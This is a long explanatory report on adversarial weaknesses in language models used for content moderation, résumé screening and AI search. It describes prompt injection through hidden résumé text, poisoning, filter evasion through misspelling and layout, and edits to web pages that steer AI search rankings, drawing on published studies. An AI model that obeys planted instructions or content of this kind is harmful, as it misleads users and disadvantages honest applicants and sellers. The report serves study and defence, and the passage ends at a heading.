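# Policy implications of adversarial weaknesses in language models used for content moderation, search and decision support

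## How can ordinary text mislead a model that sorts, ranks or judges?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of writing a score or a label, such as "spam", "hate speech" or "qualified". Social media companies use classifiers to decide which posts stay up, and recruiters use them to sort applications. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, now do some of this work. They also select and summarise sources when someone asks an AI search engine a question. Some of these systems only advise a person, while others decide, or largely decide, whether a text or an applicant reaches the next stage.

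People with a stake in the result can word or format a text so that the model errs in their favour. The study of such attacks, adversarial machine learning, is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates early work to 1988 and the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this non-binding taxonomy of attacks, numbered AI 100-2, to give engineers and standard-setters a common vocabulary.

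### From text to score to decision

A classifier breaks a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It combines those numbers using weights learned from examples, typically thousands of texts that people have already labelled. It then produces a score from 0 to 1, such as 0.83, where 1 means that the post almost certainly breaks the rules.

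The organisation then picks a threshold, the score at which it acts. With a threshold of 0.80, it removes a post that scores 0.83 and leaves up one that scores 0.79. A lower threshold catches more prohibited posts but produces more false positives (harmless posts that the filter wrongly flags). A higher threshold produces more false negatives (prohibited posts that the filter wrongly passes). As long as the scores of harmless and prohibited posts overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. An attacker whose post scores 0.83 only has to lower the score to 0.79 to keep the post up.

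A language model can do the same job from written instructions, without labelled examples for the task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system built this way. The developer writes an instruction asking the model to score a CV against the requirements, and the software adds each candidate's CV underneath. The model continues the text with a score or a verdict, and a threshold can turn that score into an interview or a rejection as before. NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, which labels things, from generative AI, which produces text or images. A language model that scores CVs belongs to both categories and has the weaknesses of both.

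### What counts as an adversarial input

An adversarial input is a text that someone has written or formatted on purpose to make a model err while a human reader would still judge it correctly. The formal version needs three symbols. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's label for a text *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the label a careful human would give, and let *A*(*x*) be the set of altered versions of *x* that count as fair play. Start from a text that the model gets right, so that *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*). Then *x′* is an adversarial input if

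*x′* ∈ *A*(*x*), *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*), and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

An attacker may want any wrong label, or one label in particular. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switches the classifier's label from negative to positive, though no human reader would change their mind about the review.

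The middle condition, that a human would give the same label, is almost always easy to meet with images, because an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. In text, any reader who compares the two versions can see that a word has been replaced. Small changes to text can also alter the correct answer. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an evaluation of attack methods, found this problem in the output of most of the methods it examined. One attack program that Morris and colleagues tested changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling", and the classifier switched its label from positive to negative, which was arguably correct.

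Morris and colleagues split the requirement that "a human would label it the same" into four constraints, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. Filling the words with stray digits and symbols breaks the limit on how many characters may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the fourth constraint, because it sounds wrong for the period and may make a reader suspect tampering. Some attackers don't need to satisfy all four. People who download a pirated document know it has been altered and don't care, and the same is presumably true of members of an online group who share a coded spelling.

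An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted under stated test conditions, and it depends on how strictly the altered texts are checked. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier errs, had a success rate above 80%. They then asked people whether the altered texts kept their meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale of 5, where 4 meant "agree". When they tightened the program's settings to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell below 20%. The classifiers date from around 2019, so neither figure is an estimate for current systems. The gap is still a good reason to ask who checked the altered texts behind any published success rate, and how.

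The lower figure offers little reassurance, because people can also attack a classifier by hand in few attempts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers rewrote texts word by word while watching the classifier's response. They flipped its label in about half of the cases, with an average of 10.9 tries, while some automated attacks needed thousands. This success rate counts only flipped labels. A separate group later judged whether the rewritten texts read naturally and kept their sentiment, and on those measures people did no better than the best programs.

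### Evasion, prompt injection and poisoning

Evasion means getting a prohibited text past a classifier by changing the text rather than the model. Suppose a film forum blocks posts that name the murderer in a new thriller. A member replaces one letter of the name with a digit, and the post gets past the filter even though every reader still understands it. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any altered input that changes the output of a model already in use.

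Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model will read so that the text steers the model's output. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Instruction injection uses hidden text to give the model an order. For example, in a baking contest where a language model ranks the recipes, an entrant might add white text on a white page telling the model to put their cake first. Data injection adds false or concealed content without giving an order, as when an entrant hides a list of prizes that the cake never won. Data injection was by far the more common form in the résumés studied.

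Hidden text lets attackers change a document without the reader noticing, an advantage they have with images but usually lack with text. The reader judges the page as it appears on the screen, while the model receives whatever text the software extracts from the file, including letters that are too small to read or the same colour as the background. The reader's judgement is therefore unaffected, and the condition *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*) holds trivially.

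Poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from, or the documents it retrieves, so that later outputs are wrong. In an early example, researchers added spam messages full of words common in ordinary mail to a spam filter's training data. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages, which made it useless even though it let through no additional spam. Poisoning retrieved documents works on systems that look things up before they answer. For example, someone puts a false date for a town's oldest bridge on a web page, and the model repeats it. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "poisoning attacks" for the training stage and classify attacks through doctored documents as prompt injection, though they too call one such technique "knowledge base poisoning". Readers comparing studies should check which sense each study uses.

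NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by more than the stage at which they happen. It also asks what the attacker wants, and four answers recur:

- to stop a system from working (an availability breakdown);
- to make it produce outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation);
- to extract private information (a privacy compromise);
- in generative AI, to get round the restrictions on what a model will produce (misuse enablement).

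Attacks on moderation, search and hiring systems are mostly integrity violations. The system keeps running and appears to work normally, which is a large part of the problem.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls and knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing of them and may learn only from the model's answers. Someone who posts on a social network has only black-box access but gets steady feedback, because each post either stays up or disappears. A job applicant has less information. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that employers commonly use automated screening and who controls every detail of the résumé file, but who can neither inspect the employer's system nor test it. Attackers without feedback can still practise on a different model, since an input that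 fools one model often fools another.

### Why a language model has no firm boundary between material and orders

Older software has had a related problem for decades. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces many computer security flaws to the mixing of data with commands. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Vassilev and colleagues compare language models to this case because the models also receive data and instructions through a single channel.

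David C accepts that the two look alike but argues that the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection can be fixed. Programmers can send the command and the surname separately, in a parameterised query, so the database engine cannot run the surname as a command. This works because a database handles commands and stored values as different kinds of thing. A language model only takes in a sequence of tokens and calculates which token is likely to come next. The employer's instruction and the applicant's CV enter as one sequence, and nothing in the calculation enforces a boundary between them.

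Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give priority to the employer's instructions, or scan for suspicious passages. These measures make an attack harder, but the model's underlying mechanism doesn't separate instructions from data. For that reason, David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Data injection would still work even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data. A hidden list of invented skills in a CV contains no instruction for the model to ignore. The model does what the employer asked, counts the list as part of the CV, and produces the wrong score. Preventing this means comparing the text the software extracts with what a human sees, which is a different task from keeping instructions and data apart.

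### Why average accuracy hides the weakness

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break its rules, and its filter catches 9,500 of those. The filter's recall, the share of violating posts it catches, is 95%. The 500 violating posts it misses are 0.05% of all posts.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 violating posts come from people who have learned to evade the filter, and that it catches only 20% of those. It still catches the same share of the other 8,000 as before.

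| Violating posts | Number | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people who do not adapt | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
| From people who adapt | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Recall drops from 95% to 80%, and the number of misses quadruples. But misses rise only from 0.05% to 0.2% of all posts. If the filter makes no other mistakes, its overall accuracy falls from 99.95% to 99.8%, which a manager could easily mistake for normal variation. Someone who measured only the adapted posts would report an attack success rate of 80% for the same filter. If every rule-breaker adapted, the filter would miss 8,000 of the 10,000 violating posts, and its overall accuracy would still be 99.2%.

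Vassilev and colleagues describe the same contrast as one between average-case and worst-case performance, and they report that systems tuned for accuracy alone tend to do poorly against attack. Part of the reason is the source of the test data. A filter's 95% score on last year's posts measures how well it handles those posts, few of which may have been written to evade it.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish two ways in which new inputs can differ from earlier ones. The change can be accidental, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images, or deliberate, as when an adversary chooses changes for their effect on the output. EU law treats accidental changes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. An accidental change may or may not hit a model's weak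 spot, whereas an adaptive attacker, who knows of a defence and adjusts the attack to suit, searches for that weak spot.

### Who is involved

Vassilev and colleagues note that in generative AI several organisations often share the work of collecting data, training a model and building an application on it. In résumé screening, for example, the model developer trains a general language model. A software company that builds a screening tool on that model and sells it under its own name is the provider, though one firm can be both developer and provider. The employer that screens its applicants with the tool is the deployer. The developer can retrain the model, the provider decides how the tool extracts text from a file, and the deployer decides whether a low score ends an application or only sends it to a human.

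Anyone who can put text where the model will read it can be an attacker, including an applicant, a spammer or a company that wants an AI search engine to recommend its products. Attackers don't need to break into the system, because they can submit a CV, publish a web page or post on a social network as ordinary users do.

The people affected often have no contact with the attacker. When a third party plants text in a document, the harm frequently falls on the user who asked the model for help. In hiring, a padded résumé pushes honest applicants down the list, and in moderation, the harm falls on the people an abusive post targets. Defences can also harm people, because a filter strict enough to stop disguised abuse will also take down some harmless posts by people who write in an unusual way.

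## How easily can automated content moderation be misled, and whose speech suffers?

In February 2017 Google and its offshoot Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 100. That same month Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested it on altered versions of nine insulting comments from its demonstration page (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). When they misspelled or broke up the offensive words, scores fell from between 79 and 91 to between 2 and 20. When they negated the insults instead, so that a comment said someone was *not* an idiot, the scores stayed between 65 and 84. A spellchecker can undo many misspellings, so Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan replaced whole words (*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, 2022). Some of their attacks drew on 8.5 million deleted tweets that several classifiers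 had failed to flag, and in every case they tuned the wording on one classifier before testing it on another. Perspective caught 68% of the unaltered offensive tweets in their test set, and the attacks lowered that figure by 15 to 34 percentage points.

Google has updated Perspective since 2017, with mixed results. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that the service improved greatly after early complaints that it scored harmless comments as toxic for mentioning a race, religion or gender. But *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language after an update. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which focuses on negated insults, reports no significant improvement since the 2017 tests. It also cites Google's advice against using the software for automated moderation, because the models "make too many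 errors".

Large language models now moderate content too, and the best of them handle misspellings and swapped words far better than older systems.

### Text that people can read and models miss

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) used three older attack programs to alter letters or swap words in short harmful texts. Only 8% to 13% of the altered texts got past OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. About 32% got past Perspective, but the attacks may have added little, because Perspective had already missed 6% to 38% of the unaltered texts, depending on the kind of harm.

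Yang and colleagues then tried a method that language models handle much worse. They placed a short abusive phrase inside a favourable review, of a hotel for instance, and used layout and emphasis to make the phrase stand out to human readers. The moderation model received mostly friendly words. This reverses the trick of the job applicant who puts white text on a white page, which relies on the model reading what people cannot see.

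An attack like this matters only if people can still read the abuse, so the researchers tested that first. In an online survey, 120 participants compared 108 layouts in pairs. Another 250 people saw the best 21 layouts and typed out any harmful words they found. With the most legible layout, they found the harmful phrase 92% of the time. The researchers then gave each moderation system one attempt at texts in that layout. The results below are ranges across five kinds of harm: hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults.

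| Moderation system | Unaltered texts caught | Altered texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |

With three attempts per text, an attacker got up to 100% of the texts past moderation using layouts that at least 86% of participants could read. A larger model was no safer, and four small classifiers of an older type caught 15% to 20% of the altered texts, more than GPT-4o did.

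Yang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between human eyesight and the way models process text. That is probably only part of the explanation, since mixing the abuse into a friendly review, with no special formatting, got about 70% of texts past Perspective. The recognition rate is presumably higher than it would be for someone scrolling through reviews on a phone, because the participants knew they were looking for harmful language. They weren't simply guessing, though, since other participants who saw only harmless texts reported harm in about 3% of cases. The table includes no general-purpose models from the 2026 generation, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

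Attackers who can inspect a model can mislead it more directly, by using its internal calculations to find the word swaps most likely to change its verdict. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested a program that does this in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, a paper they have since revised. The program succeeded on 80% of 2,000 statements about minority groups against Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta. It succeeded on between 33% and 69% of texts against classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two smaller and older language models. The paper also reports that attacks cut accuracy to nearly zero, but this can only describe the texts on which the attack worked, because a 33% success rate leaves accuracy across all the texts far above zero.

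Meta publishes the weights of Llama Guard 2, so anyone can run this attack on a private copy. If a platform keeps its model secret, attackers must practise on a different one, which worked less well in these tests. Texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa misled Llama Guard 2 in at most 15% of cases overall, although the rate for hateful statements about minorities was 31% to 42%.

### A filter in use on a live platform

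Laboratory attack rates don't measure how often harmful posts evade moderation on a live platform. Yang and colleagues sent their texts to moderation services and models, not to a social network, where users may also report a post, human reviewers may check it, and the platform may limit suspicious accounts. Several platforms, including Twitch, publish totals of harmful content and of the action they took. But an evasion rate can't be calculated from the number of removed posts either, because that number doesn't include the harmful posts that got through.

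*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real conditions by testing AutoMod, the machine-learning chat filter that the live-streaming site Twitch offers streamers. AutoMod holds a suspicious message until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects it. The researchers turned its filters for discriminatory language to their strictest setting and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets in streams that no outsider could see. Two datasets contain real posts, a language model generated the third, and annotators wrote the fourth to fool hate-speech classifiers.

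Twitch's AutoMod stopped 22% of the hateful messages. In one dataset of real posts, it stopped only 19% of those that every annotator had judged offensive. On two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation, it stopped 6% to 7%. Seven openly available language models given Twitch's guidelines caught between 72% and 86% of hateful messages, in a comparison where AutoMod caught 24%. Better detection was therefore technically possible, though live chat, unlike a laboratory test, requires almost immediate decisions.

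Most of these failures involved no trickery. About 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained no swear words, which suggests that it depends heavily on particular words. To check, the researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through and replaced neutral group names with slurs, and AutoMod then blocked all 110.

A filter that relies on words is also easy to evade. The team took 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod stopped in their normal form and changed the spacing, punctuation or spelling. AutoMod stopped only 4% of the phrases after some of these changes. It still caught a few of the most notorious slurs after almost every change, so Twitch has evidently protected some words better than others.

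The same dependence on words leads AutoMod to stop harmless speech. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive terms when the speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers had a language model write educational and supportive sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs. AutoMod stopped 98.5% of these sentences at the strictest setting. It also held a message saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely.

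The audit shows how a filter in real use, at its strictest, responds to known examples of hateful and harmless speech. Neither the 22% nor the 98.5% is an estimate for Twitch chat as a whole, because the researchers chose the datasets, which may differ greatly from what viewers type, and chose the 20 phrases for their sensitivity. AutoMod stopped about 16% of the ordinary harmless messages in the four datasets. The audit covered only English, and the bots posted messages one at a time, without the usual surrounding conversation.

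It also showed, by accident, that getting past a text filter is not enough to evade a platform's defenses. Twitch kept banning the researchers' bots, probably through its measures against fraudulent accounts. The team had to open 30 developer accounts to finish the work, an effort that might have deterred an ordinary troll.

AutoMod doesn't seem to be unusual. Shukla and colleagues cite a study by Hartmann and colleagues, published at about the same time, of moderation services sold to businesses. Most of those services also let implicit hate through and blocked educational content, reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate.

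### What happens when a filter becomes stricter

After an attack, a platform will probably make its filter stricter to catch more abuse. A stricter filter also blocks more permitted speech, so some of the harm shifts from the targets of abuse to people who broke no rule.

In the earlier example, a platform had 1,000,000 posts, of which 990,000 were harmless, and its filter missed 2,000 violating posts once some users had learned to evade it. If a stricter threshold catches half of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless posts, the platform removes another 1,000 violating posts and 4,950 harmless ones. If half of these new errors fall on a minority who write 5% of the harmless posts, the stricter threshold removes 5% of that group's harmless posts and about 0.26% of everyone else's.

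The numbers in that example are invented, but AutoMod has shown a similar tradeoff. It blocked 89.5% of the educational and supportive sentences at Twitch's "Some Filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum. On a dataset of implicit hate, the stricter filtering produced a gain of only 1.1 percentage points. A streamer who chose the maximum would silence more harmless speech with almost no improvement in filtering hate, at least of this kind.

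Yang and colleagues looked for a better threshold for Azure and Perspective. No threshold gave much protection against their attack, and aggressive changes badly reduced both systems' accuracy on an even mix of harmless and harmful text.

Platforms can also clean up text before it reaches the classifier, or retrain the classifier on disguised examples. Hosseini and colleagues suggested using a spellchecker to counter misspelled insults but warned that it might raise more false alarms. This could happen if the spellchecker changes an unusual name or a dialect spelling into an insult.

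Furniturewala and Zubiaga added attacked examples to the training data of a RoBERTa classifier for Wikipedia comments. The retrained model correctly classified 59% of the attacks that had previously succeeded, but its accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 94.5% to 83.6%. Only about 8% of those comments were toxic, so even if the model missed every toxic one, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones, up from at most 6% before retraining.

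### A repair that made the filter more lenient

Some repairs cause the opposite kind of error. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's best-known result concerns attention heads, small components of a language model that control how much each word influences the processing of the others. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa they used have 144 heads each. The researchers switched off one head at a time, by setting its output to zero, and checked whether the model then judged the attacked texts correctly.

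In the RoBERTa classifier for Wikipedia comments, switching off a single attention head restored 70.4 percentage points of accuracy on texts that had fooled it. In Llama Guard 2, switching off the most effective single head restored 37.3 points. For the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, the researchers also identified the heads using half of the attacked texts and tested the repair on the other half. The results differed by no more than one point, which suggests that the weakness lies in the model rather than in the particular examples.

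Repairing the RoBERTa classifier mostly does not restore its ability to catch disguised abuse. Only 583 of the 7,400 Wikipedia comments that the researchers attacked were toxic, so at least three-quarters of the 2,415 successful attacks must have been harmless comments that the program altered until the classifier called them toxic.

In another test, the researchers separated the two directions of error by switching off two heads and varying the share of toxic texts in the test set. For the RoBERTa classifier of Wikipedia comments, accuracy changed by percentage points as follows:

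| Toxic share of the texts | Gain on attacked texts | Loss on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 36.9 |

In each row the gain is almost the same as the share of harmless texts, as one would expect if the repair corrected the classification of nearly all the harmless texts and hardly any of the disguised abuse. The loss on ordinary texts grows with the toxic share because the head that the attack exploited also detects abuse. The paper reports a loss of no more than 0.6 points from the repair, but about 92% of the comments in that test set were harmless. A platform that installed this repair to stop evasion would mainly loosen its filter.

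On machine-written statements about minorities, by contrast, the same repair raised RoBERTa's score by 27 to 38 points. The gain grew with the share of toxic statements, so the repair recovered some disguised hate speech. Retraining on attacked examples worked even better on these statements and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary text. The best repair, and the people it harms, can therefore depend on the kind of speech a platform hosts.

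### Whose speech suffers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also broke down their results by the group each text mentions. For machine-written statements, the repair restored 9.8 points of accuracy on texts about Chinese people and up to 43.2 points on those about Native Americans. For Wikipedia comments, the BERT classifier regained 49.7 points on texts that mention Black people and 57.5 on those that mention white people. Some groups had gains of 90 or 100 points, but each of those figures comes from fewer than 30 texts.

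The paper concludes that vulnerability to attack is unequal across groups, but these figures show how much one repair helps with text about each group, not how often attacks on such text succeed. They are still a good reason to test a repair on text about each group before relying on its average result.

The AutoMod audit gives no stable ranking of groups either. With only the disability filter on, AutoMod stopped 44% of hateful messages about disability in the dataset that annotators wrote to fool classifiers, but 3% in the machine-generated one. A platform's estimate of how well its filter protects disabled people would therefore depend heavily on which dataset it used for testing.

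Moderation filters tend to let through insults against a minority if the language is polite, and to block people who use a sensitive word to explain it, reclaim it or argue against it. Those people are likely to include many members of the minorities that the filter is supposed to protect, so it can pass insults about them while blocking their replies.

*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* offers an explanation for Perspective's early errors that involves no attacker. Most of the training comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic, and people had labelled most of them correctly in context, but the model learned to associate the mention itself with toxicity.

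An attacker could create such an association on purpose by poisoning the training data. Perspective's demonstration page invited users to comment on its scores, and Hosseini and colleagues inferred that the system learned from the replies. If so, people could submit false corrections until the system gave low scores to phrases they chose. The same method might make the system flag a group's ordinary vocabulary, much as poisoned spam filters learned to block legitimate mail. Hosseini and colleagues described the risk but did not attempt the attack.

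Twitch's comparable feature, Smart Detection, was still in trial at the time of the audit, and Shukla and colleagues did not test it. It learns only from moderators' decisions in the streamer's own channel, which should make it harder to poison than a form that anyone can fill in.

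## How far can outsiders steer the answers of AI search?

When someone asks an AI search engine a question, it looks up web pages and a language model writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results, work this way, as does ChatGPT when it searches the web. The model reads whatever those pages contain, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing the answer.

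### From question to answer

*Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) describes the simplest version of AI search. A search engine takes the question and returns a list of results, each with an address, a title and a snippet (a short extract from the page). A language model reads the list, picks the results that look most relevant and writes an answer that cites them. More elaborate systems turn the question into several searches, open the pages and search again until they have enough for an answer.

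An outsider can intervene at each stage. Long-established search engine optimisation techniques can get a page into the results. The page's wording can then lead the model to prefer it to competing pages, and a false claim on the page may end up in the answer.

Spammers pushed pages up search rankings long before AI search. But someone who reads a list of results also sees the rival pages, and can often tell from the web address who runs each one. An AI answer merges several sources into one text. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* that a claim from one website with a stake in the matter can then look like the model's own judgement. Most of these answers link to their sources, but many readers don't follow the links. Smirnov cites a report that some publishers lost 58% of their clicks because of AI overviews.

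### One false article on live search products

The journalist Thomas Germain tested several live products for the BBC in February 2026. On his own website, he published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews repeated the ranking when he asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

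The test shows that one person with no special access can plant a falsehood in several major products at almost no cost. But probably no other page on the web ranked journalists by how they eat hot dogs, so the models had no competing source. A question about mortgages brings up many competing pages, some from well-known institutions, and a new article on a personal website might never reach the model. One niche query therefore can't show how often such attempts succeed on common search topics. It also isn't enough to show that Claude is harder to mislead, and Caville and colleagues later steered two Claude models towards businesses of their choice.

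The BBC also reported attempts to shape AI answers about health and personal finance, where a false answer can do real damage. These examples show that the problem extends beyond jokes, but they don't show how common it is, because a journalist looking for manipulated answers will find some even if they are rare.

Search companies could do something about the hot-dog case without detecting lies. They could tell readers when an answer relies on a single page, especially one written by the person the answer praises.

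### Moving a product up the list

To measure how well outsiders can steer answers against real competition, researchers need to run many queries and keep the rival pages the same each time. Live search results change constantly, so researchers have mostly simulated the search product, or part of it.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report the highest success rates in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They collected Amazon search results for 3,000 products in 15 categories, then gave each list of ten products to a language model through its programming interface and asked it to rank them. In each list, they tried to promote the last-place product by adding text to its description. Without the added text, none of these products reached the top five.

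The researchers called their method CORE and tried three kinds of text. The first was a string of mostly meaningless characters, which a program had tuned on a small, freely available model. The second was a step-by-step argument for choosing the product, and the third was a review in the voice of a satisfied customer. For the argument and the review, a language model wrote a draft, saw how the ranking changed, and revised the draft until the product had risen far enough. For home and kitchen products, the share of targeted products that reached first place was as follows:

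| Model | Meaningless string | Step-by-step argument | Invented review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 81% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 | 34% | 83.5% | 82% |
| Grok-3 | 30.5% | 77% | 78.5% |

Across all categories, the best strategy put the product first in 80.3% of cases and in the top three in 86.6%. The four models tested are no longer current, and none ran a live search. An outsider on the open web would also have to get the page into the search results, which the researchers assumed had already happened.

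Jin and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. If *k* is a product's place in the original list, then the chance *P* that the language model ranks it first follows

log *P* = *f* − *λk* + *c*,

where *f* measures how well the product's text suits the query, *λ* is the penalty for each place further down, and *c* is a constant. Suppose that *λ* is 0.5. A product in tenth place then has only about 1% of the chance of an equally well-described product in first place, because it is nine places lower and *e*<sup>−4.5</sup> is about 0.011. To make up the difference, a seller has to raise *f* by 4.5 through better or more manipulative text. A seller who already ranks high needs much less.

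A product's place in the list also matters more again when several sellers use these methods. In another test, the researchers gave each of the top three products a different kind of added text. The invented review won 71% to 75% of the time when it belonged to the first product, but only 26.5% to 30% when it belonged to the third and the first had a step-by-step argument. If manipulation became widespread, much of the advantage might return to sellers who ranked high to begin with, and honest sellers would fall behind both high-ranked and low-ranked manipulators.

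### How much the success rate depends on the test

A later study, *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), found much lower success rates with the same attacks. It tested CORE's arguments and reviews on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, and allowed at most five revisions. It also used a simulated search, with Amazon listings and a smaller set of web page passages. The arguments got their target into the top three in 47% of cases and into first place in 33%. The reviews got theirs into the top three in 67% of cases and into first place in 56%. Without an attack, the target reached the top three in 16.5% of cases.

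The gap remains when the web passages are excluded. In a subset of 240 attacks on Amazon listings, the target reached the top three in 49% of cases, while Jin and colleagues reported 83% to 90% for the same kinds of text on home and kitchen products. The model and the limit on revisions may both have contributed. The study shares three authors with the CORE paper, so its test conditions are unlikely to have been chosen to make CORE perform badly.

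A July 2026 study by Caville and colleagues came closer to real AI search. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for recommendations in named cities, such as the top five restaurants or the top three operators of a wildlife tour. Anthropic's tools searched the web and fetched the pages. The researchers then saved the pages, edited one offline, and gave the whole set back to the model in the same order. The edited page was usually an independent blog or guide that mentioned the business they wanted to promote, but in two of the eight set-ups it was the business's own site.

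A second language model had up to 20 attempts to find an edit that put the chosen business first. It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. With the original pages, the business never came first in 160 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. When the researchers replayed each winning edit ten times in new sessions, the business came first in 80.5% of the replays.

The 50% success rate combines two groups of trials. In the first, the researchers tried all 23 of their editing techniques and succeeded in 40 of 92 trials. In the second, they tested eight techniques that had done well on new questions, and succeeded in 22 of 32. The first group's rate, 43%, is the better estimate for the techniques as a whole, but it rests on only four combinations of question and model.

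Repeated attempts made success much more likely. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded at the first attempt. Of the 46 trials in which Sonnet 5 faced all 23 techniques, none succeeded at the first attempt, but 26% had succeeded after 20. On the live web, an attacker has to wait for the search engine to index each edit to a page, so 20 attempts would be slow. But an attacker can also test edits offline, as the researchers did, and publish only the version that works. Caville and colleagues did not test whether their edits would work in a live search, which might rank the page lower, filter it out or extract a different part of the text.

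### Plain claims work better than orders

For anyone designing a defence, the most useful finding is that planted text worked better when it made ordinary claims than when it gave the model orders. Caville and colleagues succeeded in 10 of 12 trials when they put claims in the visible text of a page, such as a list with the chosen business at the top, but in only 2 of 12 when they put orders there. Claims also moved the business further up the rankings than orders did in the hidden descriptions of links and images.

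Like a padded CV, the claims are a form of data injection, so they would work even on a model that ignored every instruction in the text it reads. A search model also cannot disregard a page because it calls one hotel the best in the city, since honest pages make such claims too and they are what the user asked about.

Smirnov's experiments show that rewriting one search result's snippet can be enough to get it cited in a simulated AI overview. He simulated the overview by giving a model seven to ten real search results for a shopping query and asking it to pick the three most relevant. He also trained a very small language model to rewrite one result's snippet, at a similar length, so that the overview would cite it. The training failed until the small model could also see the competing snippets, which suggests that a snippet has to be better than its rivals, not just good in general.

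The training worked against overviews that ran on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, but not against those that ran on GPT-5 mini. When Smirnov shuffled the parts of the search results, GPT-5 mini's choices depended more on the web address than on the snippet. A model that relies on addresses is harder to sway with wording, but presumably it also favours established sites over small ones with better information. Smirnov acknowledges that the training may equally have failed against GPT-5 mini because of the limits of his method.

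Smirnov argues that the models have fixed preferences, because in 48 of 90 queries they cited the same result in all seven runs, despite changes to the order, the instructions and the model. If the model picked three of seven results at random, a given result would appear in all seven runs with a probability of (3/7)<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.3%, and some result would do so in fewer than two of the 90 queries on average. But random choice is a weak standard, since a good search engine should also keep citing the best result. Smirnov replies that most of the results were relevant. In a search for Starbucks gift cards, for example, the models cited a Best Buy page in all seven runs and Starbucks's own page in only two.

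Smirnov found it harder to get harmful content into an overview, though he made only a few attempts. When he added harmful text to a result's title, the model left that result out. In the one attempt that worked, he put an absurd claim about watch straps into a competitor's snippet, and the rewriting program copied it into the snippet it was improving. The overview then cited the result with the rewritten snippet. A business that uses such a program could spread a rival's falsehood without knowing it.

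### Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

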